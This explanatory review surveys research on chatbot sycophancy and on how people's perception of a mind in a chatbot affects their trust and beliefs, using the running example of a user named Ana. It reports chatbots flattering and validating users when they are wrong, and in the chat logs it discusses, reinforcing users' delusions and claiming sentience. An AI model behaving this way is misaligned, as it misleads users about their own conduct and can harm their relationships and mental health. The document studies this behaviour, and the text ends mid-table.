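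We can't estimate from these posts how many users notice, because the researchers searched for people already discussing the subject, and users who notice nothing have no reason to post about it. The posts are more useful for showing which signs people rely on. Flattery is easy to see in a single reply, but noticing that a chatbot follows the user's wording usually takes a second reply for comparison. The two chatbots in the debugging study were similarly pleasant, which may help explain why so few students could tell them apart. Ana's reply was sympathetic without calling her wonderful, and she saw only one version of it.

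### Knowing about it and relying on it anyway

The interviews in *Invisible Saboteurs* also contain some evidence of people not applying what they know. When the researchers asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 of the 24 students described ones that changed their answers to agree. Eight of those 12 hadn't identified sycophancy in the chatbots they had just used. Knowing that chatbots could behave this way didn't help them recognise it while they were absorbed in a task. One of the eight said that when you're stuck in your head, you carry on down the same path and don't notice.

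Another student did realise they were relying on the chatbot too much, but lacked the expertise to judge its advice and had no other way to proceed, saying "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Ana is in a better position because she knows more about the dinner than the chatbot does, but she would have to go back over the parts of the story she left out.

One Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT's praise had convinced them their project would succeed. They lost confidence in the project and gave it up after learning that people considered this praise a deliberate feature of the product. Apparently they had treated the praise as a real assessment until they knew more about where it came from, and then discounted it heavily. But they learned that the chatbot was designed to please, not that it had been repeating their own opinion, so their reaction is closer to how people treat a flatterer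 than to how they treat their own pep talks.

Other users in the same discussions defended the affirmation, especially for people going through trauma or isolation. Some compared it to unconditional positive regard, a therapist's acceptance of a client whatever the client says, which the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy. A person who values a chatbot for this reason hasn't necessarily lost track of which ideas were their own. They may feel better because the response was kind, without becoming any surer that they were right.

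## What it changes to see a mind in the chatbot

A chatbot's kindness may mean more to Ana if it feels as though somebody is being kind to her, even if she doesn't believe the chatbot cares about her evening. Whether that feeling also makes her surer that she was right to cancel probably depends on the kind of mind she sees in the chatbot. If it seems able to judge her conduct, she has a different reason to believe its reply than if it seems able to feel for her.

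### Thinking and feeling

The distinction between agency and experience comes from a web survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Respondents saw photos and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a robot. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain. For each of the 78 possible pairs of characters, the respondent rated on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity. From 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers worked out how much of each capacity people saw in each character. They then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters. For example, a character that seems able to feel fear usually seems able to feel pain too.

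Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes two groups of mental capacities. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, rage and joy, while agency included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. Recognising emotions also belonged to agency, so Ana could think a chatbot was very good at noticing her guilt and still think it felt nothing.

Most people seem to see language models in roughly this way, as clever but hardly having views of their own. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 US adults to rate the models on 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.6 and emotional ones 1.8. In a second study, the emotional items were having intentions, beliefs, thoughts, free will and self-awareness. They averaged about 2.2, compared with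 5.2 for items such as knowing things and reasoning. These results count against the claim about Ana, which depends on the reply seeming like the opinion of a partner with its own view.

### Treating a machine as a person

In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three conditions that make people more likely to anthropomorphise. People know human minds best, so they use that knowledge to make sense of anything that behaves like a person, especially if they know little about how it works. They also anthropomorphise more when they want to explain or predict what something will do, and when they lack human company. Ana meets all three conditions to some degree. The chatbot writes fluent sentences to her, she can't see how it arrives at them, and she has just let down someone she is close to. Dohnány and colleagues also note that loneliness makes people more likely to see human qualities in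 their gadgets.

Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people also follow social rules with machines they don't think have minds. In one of their experiments in the 1990s, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave it higher ratings when that computer collected the ratings than when a different one did, much as people soften their criticism of someone who is in the room. The participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. On this account, a few cues such as language and turn-taking are enough to trigger a social habit, and people don't consider whether it makes sense.

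Something similar happens with chatbots. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper from 2026, cites a review in which users ascribed beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledged had none. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 47-year-old man said of ChatGPT, "I felt cared for and listened to", although he knew he wasn't talking to a human. If people can respond like this to something they know is a machine, a questionnaire about whether ChatGPT has feelings may be a poor predictor of how Ana will react to a sympathetic reply. For the same reason, telling her that ChatGPT has no feelings may not change her reaction much.

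### Two reasons to believe a chatbot that agrees

Ana could give the chatbot's agreement extra weight because she feels that somebody has listened to her, thought about what she did and cared enough to answer. Seeing it as a machine could have the same effect. A machine has no stake in the quarrel and doesn't need her to like it, so its verdict may seem more impartial than a friend's.

These two routes predict opposite effects of making the chatbot more human-like. If it has a name, a warm tone and some sympathy, its agreement should influence Ana more if she values a mind behind the reply, and less if she values a machine's impartiality. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies had more effect on people who saw the chatbot as objective, which fits the second route better.

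Both effects can occur in the same person, and the likelihood ratio shows how they combine. In the earlier example, one agreement from an impartial chatbot raised Ana's confidence from 50% to 60%. Suppose a more human-like version seems to her a better judge. When it judges honestly, she expects it to agree 70% of the time if she is right and 30% of the time if she is wrong. But she also suspects that it sometimes agrees out of kindness.

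| Replies that Ana thinks are just kindness | Her belief after one agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One in five | 63% |
| One in three | 60% |
| One in two | 57% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the human-like version can persuade her either more or less than the plain one, depending on how kind she expects it to be. The two effects cancel at one reply in three.

The two routes correspond loosely to the two dimensions of mind perception, agency and experience. A good judge needs agency, whereas wanting to spare Ana's feelings seems to require experience. So "human-like" may be too broad a description of a chatbot to predict anything. Making a chatbot seem thoughtful could have the opposite effect from making it seem affectionate.

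Neither route corrects for what Ana left out of her story. On the second route, a flat tone could even obscure where the reassurance came from more than a warm tone would, contrary to the claim's assumption.

### Believing that a person is there

Researchers who study virtual worlds call a figure an avatar if a person controls it and an agent if software does. *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments that compared the two and found that figures had more social influence when people believed a person was controlling them. The paper uses "agency" to mean who people think is in control, not how much planning or thought they see in the figure. The result supports the first route in a general way, since people respond more strongly when they think another mind is present. But the paper counts many kinds of response as influence, so it doesn't establish that people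 change their opinions more. The software of that time also couldn't discuss a personal matter, such as a birthday dinner, in much detail.

A later experiment was closer to Ana's situation because its messages were meant to make people feel understood. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, separated who wrote a message from who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and by AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, so the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

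The label has a similar effect when the words don't differ. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which every participant received an AI-written response labeled as the work of either a human or an AI. People rated the responses labeled as human as more empathetic, though less so if they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. Some of the value of sympathy therefore seems to depend on believing that a person made the effort to give it.

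That is good evidence for the part of the first route that concerns care. It is much weaker evidence about belief, because Ana could feel very well understood and still think she had treated her sister badly. She also already knows that she is using a chatbot, and an experiment that switches the author from an AI to a human makes a much bigger change than a company does by giving a chatbot a friendlier tone.

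### Comfort from something that can't look down on you

In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people can also feel better when they think no person is there. In one of their experiments, 600 US employees imagined arriving late for work because of a traffic jam, and listened to a recording of a supervisor who was rude about it. They wrote about what had happened and how it made them feel, and then heard a supportive message. Everyone heard the same message, but half believed it came from a coworker and half believed it came from an AI.

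People who believed the message came from an AI reported less anxiety (3.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7) and less stress (3.0 compared with 3.4). They also worried less about what the support giver thought of them, and this statistically accounted for part of the differences in anxiety and stress. In a second experiment with 1,099 people, the AI had the same advantage over a stranger at a support hotline, so the effect doesn't depend on the human being a colleague they would see again.

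Raveendhran and Foulk collected these data in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but they found lower fear of judgement and better well-being again in 2023, when people talked to a real chatbot or a real person about a bad encounter they had had. They attribute the results to what people expect of humans and AI. In a pilot study, people rated humans' capacity to judge others negatively at 6.2 out of 7 and AI systems' at 3.8. The gap was wider for empathy (6.4 and 2.7).

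These results are compatible with those of Yin and colleagues. Somebody who can understand Ana can also think badly of her, so seeing more of a mind in the chatbot could make her feel both better understood and more exposed. Everybody in the two 2021 experiments received support, so it isn't clear whether the AI comforted people or the thought of a human listener added to their distress. The experiments again measured how people felt, not whether they thought they had been right.

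Fear of judgement might still affect what Ana comes to believe, because it could change what she tells the chatbot. Raveendhran and Foulk cite earlier work in which people were more willing to disclose sensitive information to a virtual interviewer than to a real one. If a plainly mechanical chatbot made Ana less ashamed, she might mention that her sister had already moved the dinner for her, and the reply would then be based on a fuller account. A more human-like chatbot could make her more guarded, and its reply could then reflect more of her own view, even before she considered whether to discount it.

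### Whose advice people take

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared what people thought of ChatGPT's mind with whether they followed its advice. In the study, 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task before, and it was right about 62% of the time, much like the participants' own answers. It conflicted with their answer on 39% of the questions, and on those they switched 58% of the time.

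Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, half related to intelligence and half to experience. About 43% gave consciousness the lowest possible rating. Consciousness ratings correlated slightly negatively with taking advice (r = −0.10). A Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against a positive correlation, but couldn't distinguish a slight negative correlation from none.

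Intelligence was a much better predictor. In a regression with both dimensions, each extra point on the intelligence rating went with a rise of 0.31 percentage points in how often people switched to ChatGPT's answer, and each extra point on the experience rating went with a fall of 1.04. For a typical participant, that fall was probably well under one percentage point. The regression lets the two ratings interact, so each figure seems to describe a person whose other rating was zero. Zero is fairly realistic for experience, which averaged 12, but not for intelligence, which averaged 59.

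People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more often. A study that only asked about trust would have reached the opposite conclusion about consciousness.

These findings favour a version of the first route in which people care whether the chatbot can judge, not whether it can feel. But the capacity to feel doesn't help with comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that it may matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. Their measure, like the weight of advice, also can't detect the effect of agreement, which is what Ana gets from her chatbot.

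### Why the correlations don't settle it

None of these correlations show that human-like framing makes people trust a chatbot. Trust may come first, since someone who has had good advice from ChatGPT for a year may conclude that it is intelligent. The experiment by Colombatto and colleagues shows little sign of this. People rated ChatGPT's intelligence about the same before and after the advice task, and the accuracy of the advice they received made no clear difference. But the task was only 40 questions about populations, too few to undo whatever people had already concluded from using ChatGPT at home.

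A third factor may also produce both the trust and the impression of a mind. If loneliness makes people see minds in machines, as Epley and colleagues proposed, it could also make them rely on a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask. Making the chatbot less human-like would then do little to change their reliance. Some people may also choose high numbers on every scale, which would create a correlation between two ratings but not between a rating and a decision. Colombatto and colleagues found this pattern for consciousness.

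Dohnány and colleagues regard emotional relationships with chatbots as a serious risk, but they concede there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to influence. To get such evidence, researchers have to randomly assign people to different framings of the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues did this with videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. The companion video led people to see more of a mind in the models. They rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the other groups, and their emotional capacities at 2.2, compared with 1.6. But if anything the companion video reduced trust, as people who had seen it trusted the models' output less than people who had seen the tool video (4.3 compared with 4.8 out of 7).

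In the second study, 604 people watched the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional system called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video, with no significant differences. The machine video did make people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself (57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all the groups). This suggests that thinking of a chatbot as a machine can help people notice faults visible on the screen. The chatbot's reply to Ana has no such fault, because it is consistent with what she wrote.

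The videos were about language models in general, and Theta's answers had the same tone for everyone. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how the chatbot itself behaved. They instructed a version of Gemini to show low, medium or high warmth and competence, in all nine combinations, and 58 people, mostly students, talked to every version. Raising warmth from low to high made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human-like on a seven-point scale and increased trust by 0.6 points. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points but had no significant effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed.

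Warmth therefore increased trust, as the first route predicts, but much less than competence did. Part of that increase may have come from perceived competence, because people also rated the warmer versions as slightly more competent. Most of the increase came between low and medium warmth, and high warmth added almost nothing more. Commercial chatbots are already fairly friendly, so making one even friendlier may barely change how much people trust it.

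Another 57 people talked to chatbot versions that differed in empathy. They found the chatbot more trustworthy when it showed that it understood their feelings, but not when it appeared to share them, although both made it seem more human-like. If the same holds for Ana, "you must have been exhausted" would make her trust the chatbot more, while "I feel so sad for you" would only make it seem more human-like.

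Some participants talked with the chatbot about relationships or a healthy lifestyle, and others about biology or American history. Those who discussed the personal topics rated it about 0.7 points more human-like but didn't trust it significantly more. However, the study measured trust with a rating, and a similar rating didn't match behaviour in the experiment on populations. Someone who asked about a quarrel with a friend could have given the chatbot a moderate trust score and still become more convinced that the friend was to blame.

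## Experiments on agreeable replies in human-like form

Researchers can only tell whether a human-like chatbot changes what people believe about their own behaviour if they measure that belief as well as trust. Cheng and colleagues measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. They varied the style of the reply in one experiment and its supposed author in another. In the third, participants discussed conflicts from their own lives in a live chat.

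### A friendly reply and a neutral one

For the style experiment, Cheng and colleagues chose four posts from r/AmITheAsshole where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. The posts dealt with extended family, shared housing, parents and children, and social expectations. They used GPT-4o's answer as the agreeable reply, then had GPT-4o write a critical reply in the same style, using the arguments of a Reddit user who had blamed the poster. GPT-4o then rewrote both replies in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same.

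Each of the 804 participants imagined being one of the posters, read one reply, and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They then used seven-point scales to rate how right their behaviour had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

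Agreement had a large effect on both ratings. Participants who read that they were in the right rated their behaviour about two points higher than those who read that they were in the wrong, and they were about 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. The friendly tone had no significant effect on either rating and didn't significantly change the effect of agreement.

The claim about Ana and the simpler idea that a human-like style makes every message more convincing both predict a wider gap between the effects of agreement and criticism in that style. The gap wasn't significantly wider, which counts against both explanations. People also didn't feel significantly more in the right after friendly replies of both kinds, as they would have if friendliness had strengthened agreement and softened criticism by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged.

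The experiment could have missed a small effect. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the margin of error for the difference between the two gaps was roughly 0.45 points either way, so the experiment would probably not have detected the average effect of 0.3 points in the earlier illustration about people with low self-esteem.

The styles also differed fairly little. The neutral replies were in GPT-4o's ordinary style and addressed the reader as "you", while the friendly ones added phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". So the experiment compared a chatbot that already wrote much like a person with one that wrote like a friend. We don't know what would happen if a chatbot gave its verdict in a form that nobody would take for a partner's opinion, such as a table of considerations with a score.

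Style did affect one judgement of the chatbot. In the neutral tone, agreement raised participants' trust in its integrity by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7. In the friendly tone, the published figures suggest that agreement hardly raised it. The difference only just reached significance, but it fits the idea that people are wary of flatterers. Any such wariness affected participants' opinions of the chatbot but not their opinions of themselves.

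### The same words from a person or an AI

The experiment on authorship used only the neutral replies. Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that another person had written the reply and the rest that an AI had. Being told this should change how much of a mind people attribute to the writer far more than a friendlier tone does.

Agreement again made people feel more in the right, by about 1.5 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about one point. Attributing the reply to a person rather than a chatbot didn't significantly change either rating or the effect of agreement. But when the reply was attributed to a person, participants trusted the author's integrity about 1.1 points more and their competence about 0.6 points more. They also thought the reply was better and said they would be more likely to go back for advice. As in the experiment on country populations,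 the more trusted source was not more influential.

The label didn't matter, perhaps because a stranger who has read only the poster's account knows no more about the conflict than a chatbot does. Participants who considered this would reasonably have treated the two alike. They may also have looked only at the arguments, which were identical. Either way, they would not have lost track of where the reply came from.

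Agreement had a greater effect on both ratings among people who thought the adviser was objective. But the researchers didn't control this impression, and people could only form it after reading the reply. If the reply convinced people that they were right or wrong, they would probably call the adviser objective. Agreement would then appear to have more effect on people who gave high objectivity ratings, even if seeing the adviser as objective had persuaded nobody. To settle this, an experimenter would have to vary how objective the adviser seems, for example by telling people whether it had heard the other side.

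In their comments, participants described the agreeable AI as "objective" and "fair". Cheng and colleagues found such descriptions about equally common among people who had received agreement and people who had received criticism, so there is no sign in the comments that participants saw agreement as less impartial. This supports the part of the claim that people can take agreement for an outside opinion, but not the part about human-like framing.

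### Conflicts from people's own lives

In both experiments, someone else had written the account that the reply was based on. Participants could imagine being the poster, but they had contributed nothing to the reply, so they had no contribution of their own to forget.

The live-chat experiment is much closer to Ana's situation. Its 800 participants recalled a real conflict, such as a time when they had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behavior as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were after agreement than after criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

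| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences were smallest in the live chats. People may be harder to sway about a conflict they lived through, since they know things the chatbot doesn't, as Ana knows about the moved dinner. But the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure. The live chats didn't vary the chatbot's style or its supposed author, so none of the three experiments made the best test of the claim, which would be to compare how people respond when their own accounts come back to them in more or less human-like form.

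Agreeable replies may also affect users simply by leaving out the other person's side. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that these replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A reply that never mentions what the birthday meant to Ana's sister could keep Ana thinking about her own tiredness, whoever she thinks wrote it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after agreement, compared with 75% after criticism.

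Of the four links in the claim, the experiments most directly tested the one about human-like framing, and they found no sign that it gives agreement more weight. The replies reflected the user's own view only in the live chats. No participant read words that they knew to be their own, so the experiments did not test whether people discount their own reassurance. People ended up surer that they were right than they would have been after criticism, but a neutral reply from a declared AI also had this effect. These results do not rule out a simpler claim, that people overlook how much the agreement depends on their own account, regardless of how the chatbot sounds.

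### How much of the effect comes from criticism

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much either contributed. Ana might be no surer of herself after an agreeable reply than after no reply, and less sure after a critical one.

Some later evidence points that way. A supplementary experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in conflict scenarios, with 1,099 participants. After one conversation, people who had used the agreeable chatbot didn't blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than people who had used the neutral one. People who blame the other person more would probably also feel more in the right, though the two aren't quite the same.

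In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy first and disagree when appropriate, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions. Participants changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

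The version that put accuracy first seemed to lower people's confidence more often. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the version without special instructions, although the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Participants also found this version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two agreeable versions scored no better than the one without special instructions.

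Extra agreement therefore added little here, while a willingness to disagree had a noticeable effect. Similarly, in the number-rule experiment, the default chatbot mainly kept confidence from falling when it should have. But Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version, and the version without special instructions was not neutral, since it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. They also note that their instructions changed warmth and tone along with agreement. Participants may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement more than the disagreement itself.

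### When praise makes agreement look suspicious

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied a chatbot's stance and manner separately. They had 224 people in the US discuss self-driving cars for about six minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot first presented the benefits and concerns, then asked for the participant's view. After that, it either argued for the participant's side or kept presenting both sides. Its language was either warm, with plenty of praise, or neutral and professional.

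Afterwards, participants rated how far the replies seemed artificial, insincere or designed to please. The researchers reversed these ratings to produce an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Manner | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic when it took the participant's side, while the neutral one seemed more authentic. This interaction was significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.033). In a further analysis, higher authenticity was associated with more trust. But praise also made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with more trust too. So a warm manner seems to raise trust in one way and lower it in another, as the distinction between independence and flattery would suggest.

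Twenty-six participants expressed scepticism about the version that both praised and agreed with them, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a 26-year-old man who had used the neutral, agreeing version didn't think it agreed with him because of its programming. "I think I was making good points", he explained. He remembered that the points were his but was mistaken about why the chatbot agreed with them, since it would also have agreed with someone who made the opposite points.

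His kind of mistake may be more common than forgetting, at least during a conversation. If Ana makes it, she'll know that the line about needing a quiet night was hers, but she'll believe that the chatbot considered it and found it convincing.

Average attitudes to self-driving cars didn't change significantly, but opposite changes among supporters and sceptics could have cancelled out, as in the earlier example of 100 people in Ana's position. Sun and Wang therefore also counted how many people kept or strengthened their original attitude. Among people who used an agreeing chatbot, 73% did so with the neutral version and 68% with the complimentary one, compared with 57% and 60% for the versions that presented both sides. They report no significance test for these differences, and with about 56 people per version, the gap between 73% and 68% is at most three people.

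The chatbot's manner also varied less than one would expect from its instructions. Participants rated the complimentary versions 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral versions 4.81. Telling a modern chatbot to avoid praise may not be enough to make it seem impersonal.

Warmth can even make a chatbot less persuasive when it isn't agreeing with anyone. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in the UK a story about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks, and a chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated. Each participant got a chatbot that was warm, personalised, both or neither. The warm version greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. The personalised version said it would explain things in terms of their work,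 studies or hobbies.

The plain version lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drop was about seven points smaller with either warmth or personalisation alone. With both, the chatbot was roughly as persuasive as the plain version. People's decisions did not differ significantly between versions. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the chat, depending on the version.

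The chatbot had no information about what participants had decided, so this experiment can't show how warmth affects reassurance. But the personalised version did mirror its users in one way, by openly using what they had told it about themselves, and this didn't make it more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the additions diluted the arguments. The emojis may also have made the chatbot seem less competent, which wouldn't apply to a warm reply without them.

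Two other results suggest that friendliness has limited value. In a US study in *CompanionSim* (2026), people found chatbots that were instructed to act like companions slightly less likable than those that weren't, and not significantly more human-like. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no evidence that flattery and validation make critical information easier to accept. Its participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

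### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments took only minutes, which gave people little time to forget. The main experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 US adults. Three groups had 12 conversations each with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had no chatbot conversations. The topics included possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so the experiment varied how much they agreed with people but not how human-like they were.

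People felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot than by the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. Their certainty about their own perspective didn't grow. It was higher with the agreeable chatbot than with the challenging one, but not significantly higher than with the neutral one.

If people had gradually lost track of where their reassurance came from, their certainty might have built up. But the researchers measured certainty at the end of each session, when the conversation was still fresh, and participants could choose new topics as they went along. The experiment lasted long enough for people to forget, but it wasn't designed to detect forgetting. The reported measures don't include how sure people still were about an earlier problem a week later, or whether they remembered who had made which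 point.

Participants with the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the agreeable group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The agreeable group was also almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends or family.

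The researchers tested one possible reason in a separate experiment, in which 592 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. Afterwards, people who had used the agreeable chatbot expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough, than those who had used the neutral one. Both effects were small, at about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation.

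If Ana feels that she has talked about the evening enough, she might not ring the friend who would have asked what her sister had done to make the dinner possible. Her view of the evening would then stay one-sided, even if the chatbot hadn't made her any surer of it.

In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot without being told which was which. Most (54.6%) chose to continue with the agreeable one. They were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who preferred the agreeable one to say theirs was the most objective. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where each person met only one version, agreeable replies had seemed as objective as critical ones. Comparing versions may make the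 difference in objectivity easier to see. Many people apparently chose the agreeable chatbot for how it made them feel, which they could do without mistaking where its agreement came from.

### Conversations that ended in delusion

Dohnány and colleagues argue that a user and a chatbot can draw each other into a loop. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that colleagues are plotting against them, and it treats the suspicion as reasonable. The person becomes more certain and makes a stronger claim in the next message. That claim is now part of the conversation the chatbot responds to, which makes further support more likely. Dohnány and colleagues compare this loop to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The same exchanges can deepen the person's attachment to the chatbot, which may make them less sceptical of what it writes.

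To illustrate the loop, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot in 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. They acknowledge that simulated users can't show how people would react, but the simulation suggests that the model tends to adapt to a user's paranoia in unhelpful ways.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines real conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had ended badly. Some responded to a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, some came through a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and others were referred by journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, then used a language model to label 391,562 messages. The model's labels agreed moderately well with those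 of human raters.

Reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said, appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. In 21.2%, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness. Such claims appeared in 18 of the 19 logs, and all 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient.

These figures can't show that summaries or claims of sentience cause delusions. Everyone in the sample had already come to harm, and there was no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots without becoming deluded. A third of the messages in ordinary conversations with GPT-4o could also be reflective summaries. The users may have had delusions before they started using the chatbots, or might have developed them anyway. Delusions have also featured television and radio, which didn't necessarily cause them.

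Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 such users to test whether user and chatbot influenced each other. They compared two statistical models of when delusional messages appeared. The model in which each influenced the other fitted the data far better than the one in which the chatbot echoed the user but had no influence in return.

Users had a strong immediate influence on the chatbot, but it faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker but lasted somewhat longer. On average, the largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages, where it roughly tripled the odds of endorsing a delusion. In a long conversation, the chatbot's replies therefore seem to depend on its own earlier messages as well as the user's, so a user who thought it only reflected them would underestimate how much it was adding.

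This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it accounts for the order of the messages. But Mehta and colleagues say it doesn't prove cause. A sleepless week or a turn in the conversation towards mystical subjects could make both sides' messages more delusional. An experiment could separate these possibilities, but encouraging delusions in people would be unethical.

It is also uncertain whether seeing the chatbot as a person makes the loop worse. Two of the researchers behind the loop argument have seen similar cases while working in UK mental health clinics. Dohnány and colleagues also cite research in which the heaviest ChatGPT users were more likely to regard it as a friend and had worse psychological and social outcomes. But they accept that direct evidence is limited, and the one experiment they cite on influence, which was about country populations, doesn't support the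 idea. The simulated users who became certain of falsehoods had no human-like impression of the chatbot.

In the chat logs, human-like framing is hard to separate from mirroring. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the odds that it would claim or imply sentience within the next three messages were 2.3 times as high as usual, and after a user expressed romantic interest, they were 3.9 times as high. So although a company can give a chatbot a name and a friendly tone, some of what made these chatbots seem like people probably came from the users.

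## Do reminders that a chatbot mirrors its user help?

If Ana overlooks how much of the reply came from her, the company could put a one-line reminder above the chat. Researchers and lawmakers have considered several kinds of notice, which would give her quite different information.

| Notice | What Ana would learn from it |
|---|---|
| "This is AI" | A machine wrote the reply, which she already knows |
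| "This may agree with you even when you are wrong" | Agreement is weak evidence that she was right |
| "This chatbot's instructions are to persuade you" | Somebody wants to change her mind |
| A display of how the reply depended on her message | The verdict rests on her own account |

Only the display would remind Ana that the chatbot mirrors her, so only it would directly test whether she had forgotten this. A warning about agreement addresses flattery, which is a different problem. Her blunt friend, for example, doesn't flatter anyone but has still heard only her side. Most experiments with users have tested AI labels, warnings about agreement or disclosures of intent, so they provide only indirect evidence about the claim.

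### The same chatbot under three banners

The closest test is in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026). As in the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns. They all used the same agreeable version of GPT-4o, which was instructed not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about one.

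The groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed there throughout. One group had no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". Two groups saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and for one of them the warning also mentioned evidence of harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares each banner with no banner. The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so −0.10 means the average was a tenth of a standard deviation lower with the banner.

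| Rating after the chat | AI label | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
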